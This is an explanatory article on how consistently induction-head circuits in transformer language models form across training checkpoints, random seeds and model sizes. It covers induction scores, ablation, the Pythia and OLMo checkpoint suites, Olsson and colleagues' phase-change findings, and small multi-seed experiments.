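# How consistent induction circuits are across training checkpoints, random seeds and model sizes

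## Induction circuits, how they are measured, and the open model suites

An induction circuit is a small group of attention heads in a transformer language model that lets the model continue a pattern already present in its context. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Okafor" once, and "Mira" appears again two pages later. The circuit raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next, even if the name never occurred in the training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked out the mechanism in two-layer transformers and named the central heads "induction heads". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported such heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, all forming early in training.

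Researchers usually describe a circuit from a single trained model. That model started from random weights, saw its training data in a random order, and was examined at a size and training step that somebody chose. Interpretability research, which tries to explain the computations inside neural networks, depends on how much of the description still holds when any of these factors change. If the circuit forms in the same way every time, work on one model carries over to the next, but if only the behaviour recurs, researchers have to redo the work for each model.

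Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers induction heads unusually promising candidates for a mechanism that generalizes across models, partly because tracking repeated tokens clearly helps predict the next token. They are also simple enough to test on synthetic data.

### Attention heads

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer in turn uses these vectors to compute a result, which it adds to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, a component called the MLP processes each position separately, while attention moves information from one position to another.

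An attention layer contains several heads side by side. The label L4·H4 means head 4 of layer 4. For a given position i, a head computes a weight A(i, j) for every position j up to and including i. The weights sum to 1, so A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head, at position i, gives to position j. To get these weights the head derives a query vector from position i and a key vector from each position j; the better the match between query and key, the larger the weight. The head then takes a value vector from each position, mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at position i. For a whole layer:

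output at i = Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · xⱼ · Vₕ · Oₕ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, Vₕ and Oₕ are the value and output matrices of head h, and the outer sum runs over all heads in the layer. The query and key matrices control where a head attends, and the value and output matrices separately control what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They also stress that the heads in a layer are independent and that their outputs add up, which determines which comparisons between models make sense.

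### The two steps of the induction circuit

The text "Mira Okafor left early . Mira" has six tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one token each. The model is at position 6 and has to predict the token at position 7.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then encodes both its own token, "Okafor", and the previous token, "Mira". Likewise, the vector at position 3 encodes "left" and "Okafor".

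The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, its query encodes the current token, "Mira". Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 also encodes "Mira". Because the query and key match, A(6, 2) is large, and the head attends to "Okafor", the token that followed the earlier "Mira". Its OV circuit then copies "Okafor" by raising its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

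Neither head can do this alone. A single head computes its attention weight from the vectors at the two positions involved, and without the earlier step the vector at position 2 contains no information about what came before it. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. They also noticed that when the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. Some heads, called attention sinks, put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. An induction head looks the same on a sentence with no repeated tokens, so researchers need text with repetitions to tell the two apart.

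In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the two-step account fits two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution this preserved, where the contribution is the increase in loss (prediction error) from ablating the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token step is therefore close to its textbook description, but these rules don't capture about a quarter of the induction head's contribution.

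A different mechanism can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of what they call pointer arithmetic, in which the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. This requires position information in the residual stream. The Pythia models, which supply much of the evidence on consistency, use rotary embeddings, which apply position inside the attention computation. Elhage and colleagues note that pointer arithmetic is not available in this form to models with rotary embeddings.

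### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens matter because a head could score well on ordinary text by relying on common word pairs.

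Prefix matching gives the usual induction score. In the simplest set-up the input is a block of L random tokens followed by one copy of the block. For a position i in the copy, the earlier occurrence of the same token is at i − L, and the token after that is at i − L + 1. The score of a head is its average attention to that place:

S = (1/L) · Σ A(i, i − L + 1), summed over i = L + 1, …, 2L

A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention where an induction head should. For example, if the block is K M P T, then L = 4 and the input is K M P T K M P T. The token at position 6 is M, which first appeared at position 2, so the target is position 3, the token P.

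| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | M | P | T | K | M |
| Attention from position 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This row contributes 0.70. If the rows for positions 5, 7 and 8 contribute 0.62, 0.66 and 0.74, the score is (0.62 + 0.70 + 0.66 + 0.74) / 4 = 0.68. A head that spread its attention evenly would get about 0.16 on this input. That is a high baseline, so real tests use longer sequences. Olsson and colleagues took 25 random tokens, repeated them four times after a start token, and averaged over ten such examples. Evenly spread attention then puts between 1% and 4% on any one position.

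Trained models score well above that level. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. Roughly thirty heads are therefore clearly specialised, while many others are slightly specialised.

Studies compute the induction score differently. With four copies of the block, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences, and it matters whether a study sums or averages the attention on the three targets, because the average cannot exceed one third. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) sums the attention on the targets and compares it with attention to randomly chosen earlier tokens. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) divides attention on the target by the level elsewhere and uses a threshold of 50 to identify induction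 heads. In Xu's sequences of 256 tokens, that threshold corresponds to between a sixth and a fifth of the head's attention. A head can easily count as an induction head in one study but not in another, so scores and head counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

A more serious weakness is that the score covers only half the definition, because it measures where a head attends but not what the head does next. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix matching and negative copying, which lower the probability of the token they attend to. The attention score alone would count these as induction heads. The 2024 study of Llama-3-8B accepts this risk, arguing that high prefix matching is specific to induction heads, while many unrelated heads copy. That seems reasonable for a rough count, but an attention score is not enough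 to show that a particular head is responsible for the behaviour.

Previous-token heads have a similar but simpler score. Trott averages A(i, i − 1) over all positions from the second to the last, which gives the average share of attention that goes one token back. Trott, too, warns that this attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a head to perform the function.

### Ablation and Jaccard similarity

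Ablation tests whether a head contributes causally to a behaviour. The experimenter switches off the head, usually by replacing its output with zeros, and measures how much worse the model does. A large drop in the model's ability to continue repeated sequences shows that this ability depended on the head. The test needs a control, because damaging any part of a network can hurt its performance. Xu removes all the suspected heads at once and compares the result with removing the same number of other heads from the same layers.

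Ablation results depend on how the ablation is done. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, in which the missing output affects everything downstream, from a pattern-preserving one, in which they record all attention patterns beforehand and force the ablated model to reuse them. A previous-token head contributes to induction by shaping where a later head attends. The pattern-preserving method keeps that contribution, so the head can look dispensable when it is not. Backup circuits can also hide a head's importance. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) points to earlier evidence of backups that become active only once the primary circuit fails, and a model that has them may perform almost as well after one important head is removed. The choice of behaviour to measure matters too. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads outside the induction circuit appeared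 to improve in-context learning, which they define as the drop in loss from early to late tokens. Their explanation is that the damage hurt ordinary prediction, so tokens that the model could also predict from context counted for more.

Jaccard similarity measures how much the lists of heads from two checkpoints overlap. It is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one checkpoint gives L4·H4, L5·H0 and L6·H2, and a later one gives L4·H4, L5·H0 and L7·H1, the lists share two of four distinct heads, and the similarity is 0.5. Two lists of six heads with three in common have a similarity of only 3/9, or 0.33, even though half of each list recurs. That is well below the 1 of identical lists but far above chance, since two random lists of six from a model with 128 heads would share 0.28 heads on average, for a similarity of about 0.02.

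Jaccard similarity also depends on the threshold used to produce the lists. A head whose score falls from just above the threshold to just below it counts as a complete loss, the same as a head that stopped attending to repetitions altogether. A low similarity is therefore not enough to show that one set of heads has taken over from another; that also requires checking the underlying scores or running an ablation.

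### What it means for two circuits to be the same

Trott proposes five axes along which a finding about one model may hold in another.

The functional axis is about whether both models contain components that do the same job, wherever these are. The developmental axis is about whether the components appear after a similar amount of training. The positional axis covers where they are in the network, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative to depth (the middle layers). The relational axis covers the connections between components, for instance whether an induction head in each model depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The configurational axis concerns geometry, specifically whether the components occupy a corresponding region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

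Trott treats function as the only standard strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Trott argues that agreement on other axes makes it more credible that the circuits are the same, and that disagreement is informative when it corresponds to a known difference between the models, such as size.

Induction circuits can agree on one axis and differ on another. A GPT-2 head that works by pointer arithmetic and a Pythia head that works through a previous-token head have the same function but differ in relations. Heads may also form at the same step in two runs but in different layers, and Trott's measurements of previous-token heads in Pythia offer some support for this. Some of the apparent agreement also follows from the definitions. If an induction circuit is defined as a previous-token head plus an induction head, every circuit that qualifies will have that relation.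 Testing the relation requires ablating the earlier head and checking whether the later one stops attending to its target.

Head identity, a sense of sameness separate from the five, is whether the same heads perform induction as a network trains. If L4·H4 performs induction at step 3,000 and again at the end of training, head identity is stable. If L4·H4 has meanwhile become an attention sink and L7·H1 now performs induction, the function has persisted but the head performing it has changed. Head identity is separate from the configurational axis because it concerns a single network over time, while that axis concerns regions of weight space, which heads with different numbers in different models could share.

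### Head numbers across seeds and across checkpoints

The restriction to a single network follows from the sum in the layer formula. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that shuffling the heads of a trained layer, while keeping each head's query, key, value and output matrices together, only reorders the terms in the sum, so the layer's output does not change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also notes that heads contribute independently, so their order does not matter.

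If a layer has eight heads, they can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders without changing the function the layer computes, and random initialisation favours none of these orders. When two runs with different seeds each develop one induction head in layer 4, the head numbers therefore match by chance one time in eight. A Jaccard similarity between the raw head lists of two seeds would mostly reflect this chance. Layers act in sequence, so reordering them changes the computation, and layer numbers can be meaningfully compared across seeds even though head numbers can't.

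The weights inside a head are also hard to compare between seeds. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the effect in the key matrix leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and the value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way. Two heads with quite different weights may therefore compute the same function. Rotary embeddings restrict which changes are possible but do not remove this problem, so comparisons between seeds need a quantity that does not depend on labels or internal coordinates. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares attention score matrices, since these record relations between tokens, and both models share the same tokens.

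Heads are even harder to match between models of different sizes. In the Pythia suite (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 16 heads each, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of 8. A head called L20·H12 therefore exists only in the smaller model. Relative depth is the best available measure of a head's position across sizes.

Within a single run, a head's label refers to the same head at every checkpoint. Training changes each head's weights in small steps and never shuffles the heads, so L4·H4 at step 2,000 is the direct continuation of L4·H4 at step 1,000. The head's function can still change during training. Because the numbering is fixed, a change in the list of induction heads within a run reflects a change in the network.

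### The open suites

This work needs models with many publicly released intermediate checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for this purpose, with eight sizes all trained on the same data in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five small sizes. Stanford's Mistral project, unrelated to the company of that name, had earlier released ten GPT-2 runs. OLMo and OLMoE are later and much longer runs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

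| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Runs | Checkpoints per run | First checkpoint after initialisation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 1 per size, and 1 more on deduplicated data | 154 | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | 300 billion |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size, counting the original | 154 | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | 300 billion |
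| Stanford Mistral GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 10 in all | 600 | – | – |
| OLMo 1B (0724) | 1B | 1 | 10 used by Xu | step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1B active, 7B in total | 1 | 10 used by Xu | step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) | 5,117 billion |

The figures for the GPT-2 runs come from van der Wal and colleagues, who don't give token counts for those runs. The figures for OLMo and OLMoE come from Xu.

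No suite in the table varies everything at once. PolyPythias includes multiple seeds but stops at 410 million parameters, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to computing costs. Above that size, the open evidence consists of single runs, so a difference between Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B could be due to size or to the random seed. Ten 7-billion-parameter runs with different seeds exist, but van der Wal and colleagues note that their checkpoints are not public.

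The design of each suite also limits what can be concluded from similarities and differences between models. The original Pythia models all trained on the same batches in the same order, which helps isolate the effect of size. But if induction circuits form at the same point in training across sizes, the shared data order might partly explain it. The PolyPythias seeds remove this shared order, but each seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so we can't tell which of the two caused a difference between seeds.

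Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their small models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. If OLMo and OLMoE follow a similar schedule, OLMo's first public checkpoint falls in the middle of that period, and OLMoE's, at 20 billion tokens, comes long after it. The two models' checkpoints can show what happens to induction heads over trillions of tokens, but very little about when the first ones appeared.

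### What Pythia's checkpoints can resolve

Each training step in Pythia processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes 2,097,152 tokens a step, and 143,000 steps make the full 300 billion. Biderman and colleagues saved the initial weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Around the time when induction heads form, the grid looks like this:

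| Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Gap since the previous checkpoint (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

The window of 1 to 3 billion tokens contains two saved checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000. Onset means the first checkpoint at which a score passes a stated threshold, so an onset "at step 1,000" means the score passed it after step 512 and no later than step 1,000. If the induction heads of one seed pass the threshold at step 520 and those of another at step 990, both seeds have their onset at step 1,000, even though the two events are almost a billion tokens apart, and no analysis of the saved weights can determine which came first.

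The checkpoint grid can also exaggerate differences. A seed that passes the threshold at step 995 has a recorded onset of step 1,000, while one that passes at step 1,005 has a recorded onset of step 2,000. The order is right, but the recorded gap is 2.1 billion tokens when the true gap is about 20 million. A difference of one checkpoint between two seeds or two model sizes is therefore weak evidence of an appreciable difference in timing.

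The choice of threshold also affects the measured onset. If a head scores 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.6 at step 2,000, its onset is at the earlier checkpoint with a threshold of 0.1 and at the later one with a threshold of 0.3. Interpolating between the two scores would give a more precise-looking date, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the rise, which fails if the score jumps suddenly at an unknown moment between checkpoints. The gap between checkpoints can also hide the order of events within a single run, such as whether the previous-token head forms before the induction head that depends on it. If both scores are low at step 512 and high at step 1,000, Pythia's saved checkpoints don't show which head formed first.

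## The first report that induction heads appear at the same time at every size

Olsson and colleagues first reported that induction heads appear at the same point in training whatever the model's size. They studied Anthropic's own models, before Pythia existed. They called the appearance of induction heads a phase change because several other measurements shift abruptly during the same period of training. They mainly wanted to show that induction heads might account for most of what language models learn from context, and they used the agreement between sizes as part of that argument.

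The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the main tools were attention scores, loss measurements and ablations. Later papers sometimes describe the study wrongly. Xu, for example, writes that it used attribution in the style of integrated gradients (a way of tracing an output back to its causes) on models of up to 100 million parameters. The mistake about size has some basis, because the ablations, the paper's strongest evidence, cover only the small models.

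### The models and the time window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, one run each. Twelve are small models of one to six layers. Half of these have only attention layers, and half also have MLPs. They trained a second set of these small models only on internet books, to see whether the data mattered. Six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The remaining models have one or two layers and were part of an architectural experiment.

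The researchers saved each small model every 50 steps during its 10,000 steps of training (about 10 billion tokens). This gave them 200 checkpoints per model, about 50 million tokens apart. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each full-scale model, most of them at step numbers that double each time (32, 64, 128 and so on).

The paper puts the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in its main argument, perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models, but at about 1 to 3 billion in its details on the small models. In the full-scale models, the checkpoints near these ranges fall at 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. As with Pythia, checkpoints this far apart hide differences in timing. Onsets at 2.2 and 4.2 billion tokens, for example, would look the same. The gap is even wider in the two largest models, because each step processed more tokens after step 2,048.

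"The same time at every size" therefore means that the heads form at times that agree to within a factor of about two, across a thousandfold range of model sizes. This is still striking, since the heads could have formed ten times later in the largest model than in the smallest. But the precise timing comes only from the small models, which differ far less in size.

### The in-context learning score

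In-context learning often means that a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues' broader measure, the drop in loss from early to late tokens, compares two positions and averages over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probability ratios. If a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, its score is −0.4, or 0.4 nats of in-context learning. The geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct token is then about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th (e to the power 0.4 is 1.49).

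The models had less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning before the phase change and about 0.4 afterwards. The amount then stayed nearly constant for the rest of training. It was also about the same in a two-layer model as in a 13-billion-parameter one. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and checked whether it depended on which token positions they compared. Comparing the last token of the 8,192-token context with various earlier ones changed little, and under some definitions the small models showed slightly more in-context learning than the large ones.

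Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount in all models, so a score that starts at the 50th token leaves out most of the effect of model size.

A constant score also doesn't show that the mechanism stayed the same. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so a later checkpoint has to gain the same 0.4 nats starting from a lower loss, which is probably harder. Olsson and colleagues suggest that additional mechanisms may contribute by then. They consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

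The score is also a poor guide to few-shot learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes learning from examples to a different set of heads, called function vector heads.

### Evidence from timing

In every model with more than one layer, prefix matching scores rise sharply in the same window as in-context learning. The training loss has a small bump there, where it falls visibly faster than just before or after. The researchers also recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 fixed tokens and plotted each model's path through training along the two directions in which these losses vary most. The path turns abruptly during the phase change in every model with more than one layer.

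"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the training window in which induction heads form. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". An induction head would cause this error, so the error is more informative than the improvement alone, although both come from a single passage.

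One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in the loss and gained little in-context learning. This fits the two-step mechanism, but one-layer models also lack everything else that depends on two layers. Olsson and colleagues note that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, which could produce both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. This alternative is harder to rule out for larger models because they have more heads to combine.

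A shared training schedule could also make models change together. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled event that explained the window, and the small models trained on books changed in the same way. However, the small models' learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ends inside their window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. The warm-up cannot be the whole explanation, because one-layer models had the same warm-up and no phase change, but it may have helped the other models change at the same time.

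### Changing the architecture

The researchers then tested the connection by making induction easier to learn. In what they call the smeared-key architecture, each head can mix the previous token's key into the current one directly, without help from a previous-token head:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. A head with s = 1 is an ordinary head. With a smaller s, the key at "Okafor" also contains some of the key at "Mira", so a single layer can find the token that followed the earlier "Mira".

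With smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the phase change, and a two-layer model did so earlier than its unmodified control. In both models, in-context learning improved when the induction heads formed. This is better evidence than matching curves because the researchers changed the model and got the result they predicted. But smeared keys help any computation that uses the preceding token, so the experiment does not isolate induction heads. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they warn against inferring much about large models.

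### Ablations in the small models

The most direct evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time at every checkpoint of the small models, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head also tended to undo the changes in per-token loss from the phase change.

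Ablation suits attention-only models because their output is close to a sum of contributions from separate heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP might rely on two heads but work well enough with one, so removing either head has little effect. Removing a head can also disturb an MLP that never used that head's information. The researchers therefore treat the ablations as only suggestive evidence about whether induction heads are the main mechanism in small models with MLPs.

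"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not include ablations of the full-scale models. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads and the 13-million-parameter model has 32, and ablating one head takes about a thousand times as much compute in the larger model. Ablating every head would therefore take roughly 50,000 times as much compute per checkpoint.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim that induction heads supply most in-context learning:

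| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |

Even the "weak" rating for large models overstates the evidence, because the paper presents smeared-key models of only one and two layers. For full-scale models, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is correlational, and the paper extends the conclusion from small models to large ones because their curves look similar.

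The researchers describe three heads in the largest model that pass the induction test on random tokens. One copies repeated text, one attends to the matching word when a sentence reappears in another language, and one finds earlier examples of the same category in a made-up labelling task. The translation head has a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier, even though its prefix matching score is higher. Heads that pass the same test can therefore behave quite differently on ordinary text, even within one model.

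### Differences behind the common timing

The position of induction heads in the network varied with model size. In the small attention-only models they formed in the last layer, while in the five- and six-layer models with MLPs more formed in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported that candidate induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly started around the middle. On Trott's axes, induction heads are consistent across sizes in function and timing but not in relative position.

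Some small models also had results that did not fit the general account. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. The ablation results for the four-layer model with MLPs were much less sharply peaked than those for the rest. Olsson and colleagues list these cases as unexplained. The differences might be due to depth or to chance in a single training run, but one run per model is not enough to tell which.

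The study therefore doesn't estimate how much the onset varies between seeds. It also doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training conditions. Apart from the change of dataset, the models within each comparison saw the same examples in the same order. All the small and full-scale models had a context of 8,192 tokens and, during the first 2,048 steps, trained on about a million tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues later found that batch size and context length predict the onset, and that adding model size doesn't significantly improve the prediction. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call the match with the phase change in the loss an "interesting coincidence" and write that researchers still know relatively little about the diversity of induction heads and how they emerge.

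Anthropic did not release the models, so other researchers could not rerun the measurements with more frequent checkpoints or new seeds. Independent tests had to use other models, and researchers could not test the timing result until Pythia was released.

The study also does not establish whether the same heads keep performing induction. It plots each head's prefix matching score through training, but its analysis covers when heads form and how much they contribute, and does not measure turnover. The in-context learning score cannot detect turnover because it describes the whole model, and would stay at 0.4 nats if one induction head faded while another took over. The ablations follow individual heads, but only in small models and up to 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth of a Pythia run. Even in that short period, the six-layer attention-only model developed an unusual head in the second half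 of training. It was not an induction head, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. Xu later followed three larger models for much longer and found that many of their early induction heads did not keep the role.

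## Small models trained several times with different seeds

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, but small models take little enough compute to train repeatedly. Singh and colleagues ran all their experiments on a 2018 laptop, where a standard training run took about seven minutes, and checked their findings on five random initialisations. They could also intervene while a network was learning, which is impossible with saved checkpoints alone.

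### The labelling task

The networks in this study learned from images and labels rather than language. Each training sequence has five items: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image from the same class as one of the first two. The network has to give that class's label. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, which a separate, frozen image network converts into vectors. The default setting has 50 characters, one image of each, and five labels. Every sequence pairs characters with labels at random, so memorising a label for each character doesn't help, and the network has to look back at the earlier items.

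The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and a vector of 64 numbers at each position. The training loss depends only on the prediction of the final label.

The loss first falls to log 2, about 0.69 nats, and stays there for a while because the network has learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence but not which of them is correct. Its accuracy is then 50%, while guessing among all five labels would give 20%. Then the loss drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The network also does well on 100 character classes and on pairs of labels that never appeared in training, so it has learned a general procedure.

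Singh and colleagues measure the induction strength of each second-layer head, which is its attention from the query to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. The correct label is the item that followed the earlier copy of the query, so the target is the same as in the usual induction score. The strengths rise during the sudden drop in the loss.

### Clamping and the three subcircuits

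To explain why the drop is sudden, Singh and colleagues start from a simple model in which three vectors have to multiply to a target. Single numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a, b and c to make their product 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². Then a grows at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · b · c

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c already equal 1, a grows at a rate of 0.9, ninety times as fast, and approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve. The loss plateaus because each factor grows slowly while the others are small, then drops suddenly as the growth of each factor speeds up the others.

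The researchers tested whether an induction circuit behaves like this by clamping parts of it. Clamping means fixing some of the network's internal activations at their ideal values from the start of training and letting everything else learn. They applied it to the circuit around one second-layer head:

| Part clamped | Loss curve while the rest learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
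| Attention of one previous-token head | Similar to no clamping |
| The whole previous-token step | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and the copying | Close to exponential |
| The whole matching operation, so that the head always attends to the correct label | Smooth exponential |

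From these curves they identify three subcircuits. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the induction head's query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. The model learns each one smoothly when the other two are already in place, and the sudden drop appears when it has to learn all three together. Most earlier accounts concentrated on the first two and treated the third as easy.

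Clamping the previous-token step also gives the second layer its inputs separately, whereas a normal network has to extract them from a single sum. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier, which may explain part of the faster learning with clamping.

More character classes in the data slow down the matching subcircuit, and more labels slow down the copying one. Neither change slows down the other subcircuit, but either one delays the drop in the full network.

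### Several heads with the same function

All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour, and head 3 became the strongest. Removing head 3 from the trained network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any of the others had almost no effect. Ablation results like these are usually taken to mean that none of the eight heads matters much.

With the other seven heads removed, head 3 reaches 98% accuracy, head 2 reaches 75% and head 5 reaches about 65%, all above the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The seven weaker heads together also reach about 98% without head 3. The heads' contributions are additive, and their total is more than the task requires. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that removing single heads can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

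The first layer also contains redundancy, since most of the strong induction heads can use more than one of its three previous-token heads. The best single route, from first-layer head 2 to second-layer head 3, gives 90% accuracy when the researchers preserve the values that the second layer copies. The other five first-layer heads also matter because they contribute to those values. Removing them while preserving the second layer's attention patterns reduced accuracy to 34%. Describing this network as one previous-token head and one induction head leaves out much of what it uses, even on such a simple task.

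The researchers also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but later than the full network did. Head 3 learned fastest alone and also became the strongest in the full network, which is consistent with the heads competing to reduce the loss. Learning speed does not explain the whole ranking, though, because head 1 was the second strongest in the full network but the third slowest alone. When head 3 was trained with any one other head, the loss curve was close to the full network's.

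The strongest induction head can differ between seeds while the loss curve stays much the same, because the loss depends on the combined output of the heads. Any of several heads can become the strongest if the initial state gives it a small advantage, and the rest will make up most of the difference.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a toy transformer with three layers and one head per layer. An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so three circuits can compete: layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Training can end in any of them or in a mixture. It tends to produce the circuit in layers 2 and 3 when one of that circuit's own parameters starts out large, but the paper describes the general outcome as complex to predict. Two runs can therefore place the circuit in different layers, a difference that renumbering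 the heads cannot remove.

### Forty heads from five seeds

Singh and colleagues repeated their main analyses on five initialisation seeds, which gave 40 second-layer heads, eight per network. For each head, they compared induction strength with the network's accuracy and loss when that was the only active second-layer head. Heads with stronger induction had higher accuracy and lower loss, and the strongest could mostly solve the task alone. The researchers describe both correlations as good but give no coefficients.

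They also compared each head's strength with its learning time, the number of sequences a network has to see before its loss falls below 0.4 · log 2 when it trains with only that second-layer head. This threshold is about 0.28 nats, or a typical probability of 76% for the correct label. In all five networks, heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full network, but this correlation was weaker than the other two.

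| Result | Across the five seeds |
|---|---|
| Stronger induction heads do better alone | Held |
| Three subcircuits explain the sudden drop | Held |
| Faster heads become stronger | Mostly held, with a weaker correlation |
| More classes or labels delay learning | Held in most seeds; 15 labels sometimes took no longer than 10 |

The exception in the last row concerns normal training, without clamping. It suggests that a moderate change in the data can have a smaller effect than the variation between initialisations. A researcher using a single seed could have concluded that going from 10 to 15 labels makes no difference.

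A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. The study also tested changing only the data order, which made little or no difference, so the variation came mostly from the initial weights. The PolyPythias runs can't separate these effects because each run changes both. The result may depend on the task, though, since random batches of these short sequences are much alike, while batches of web text vary more.

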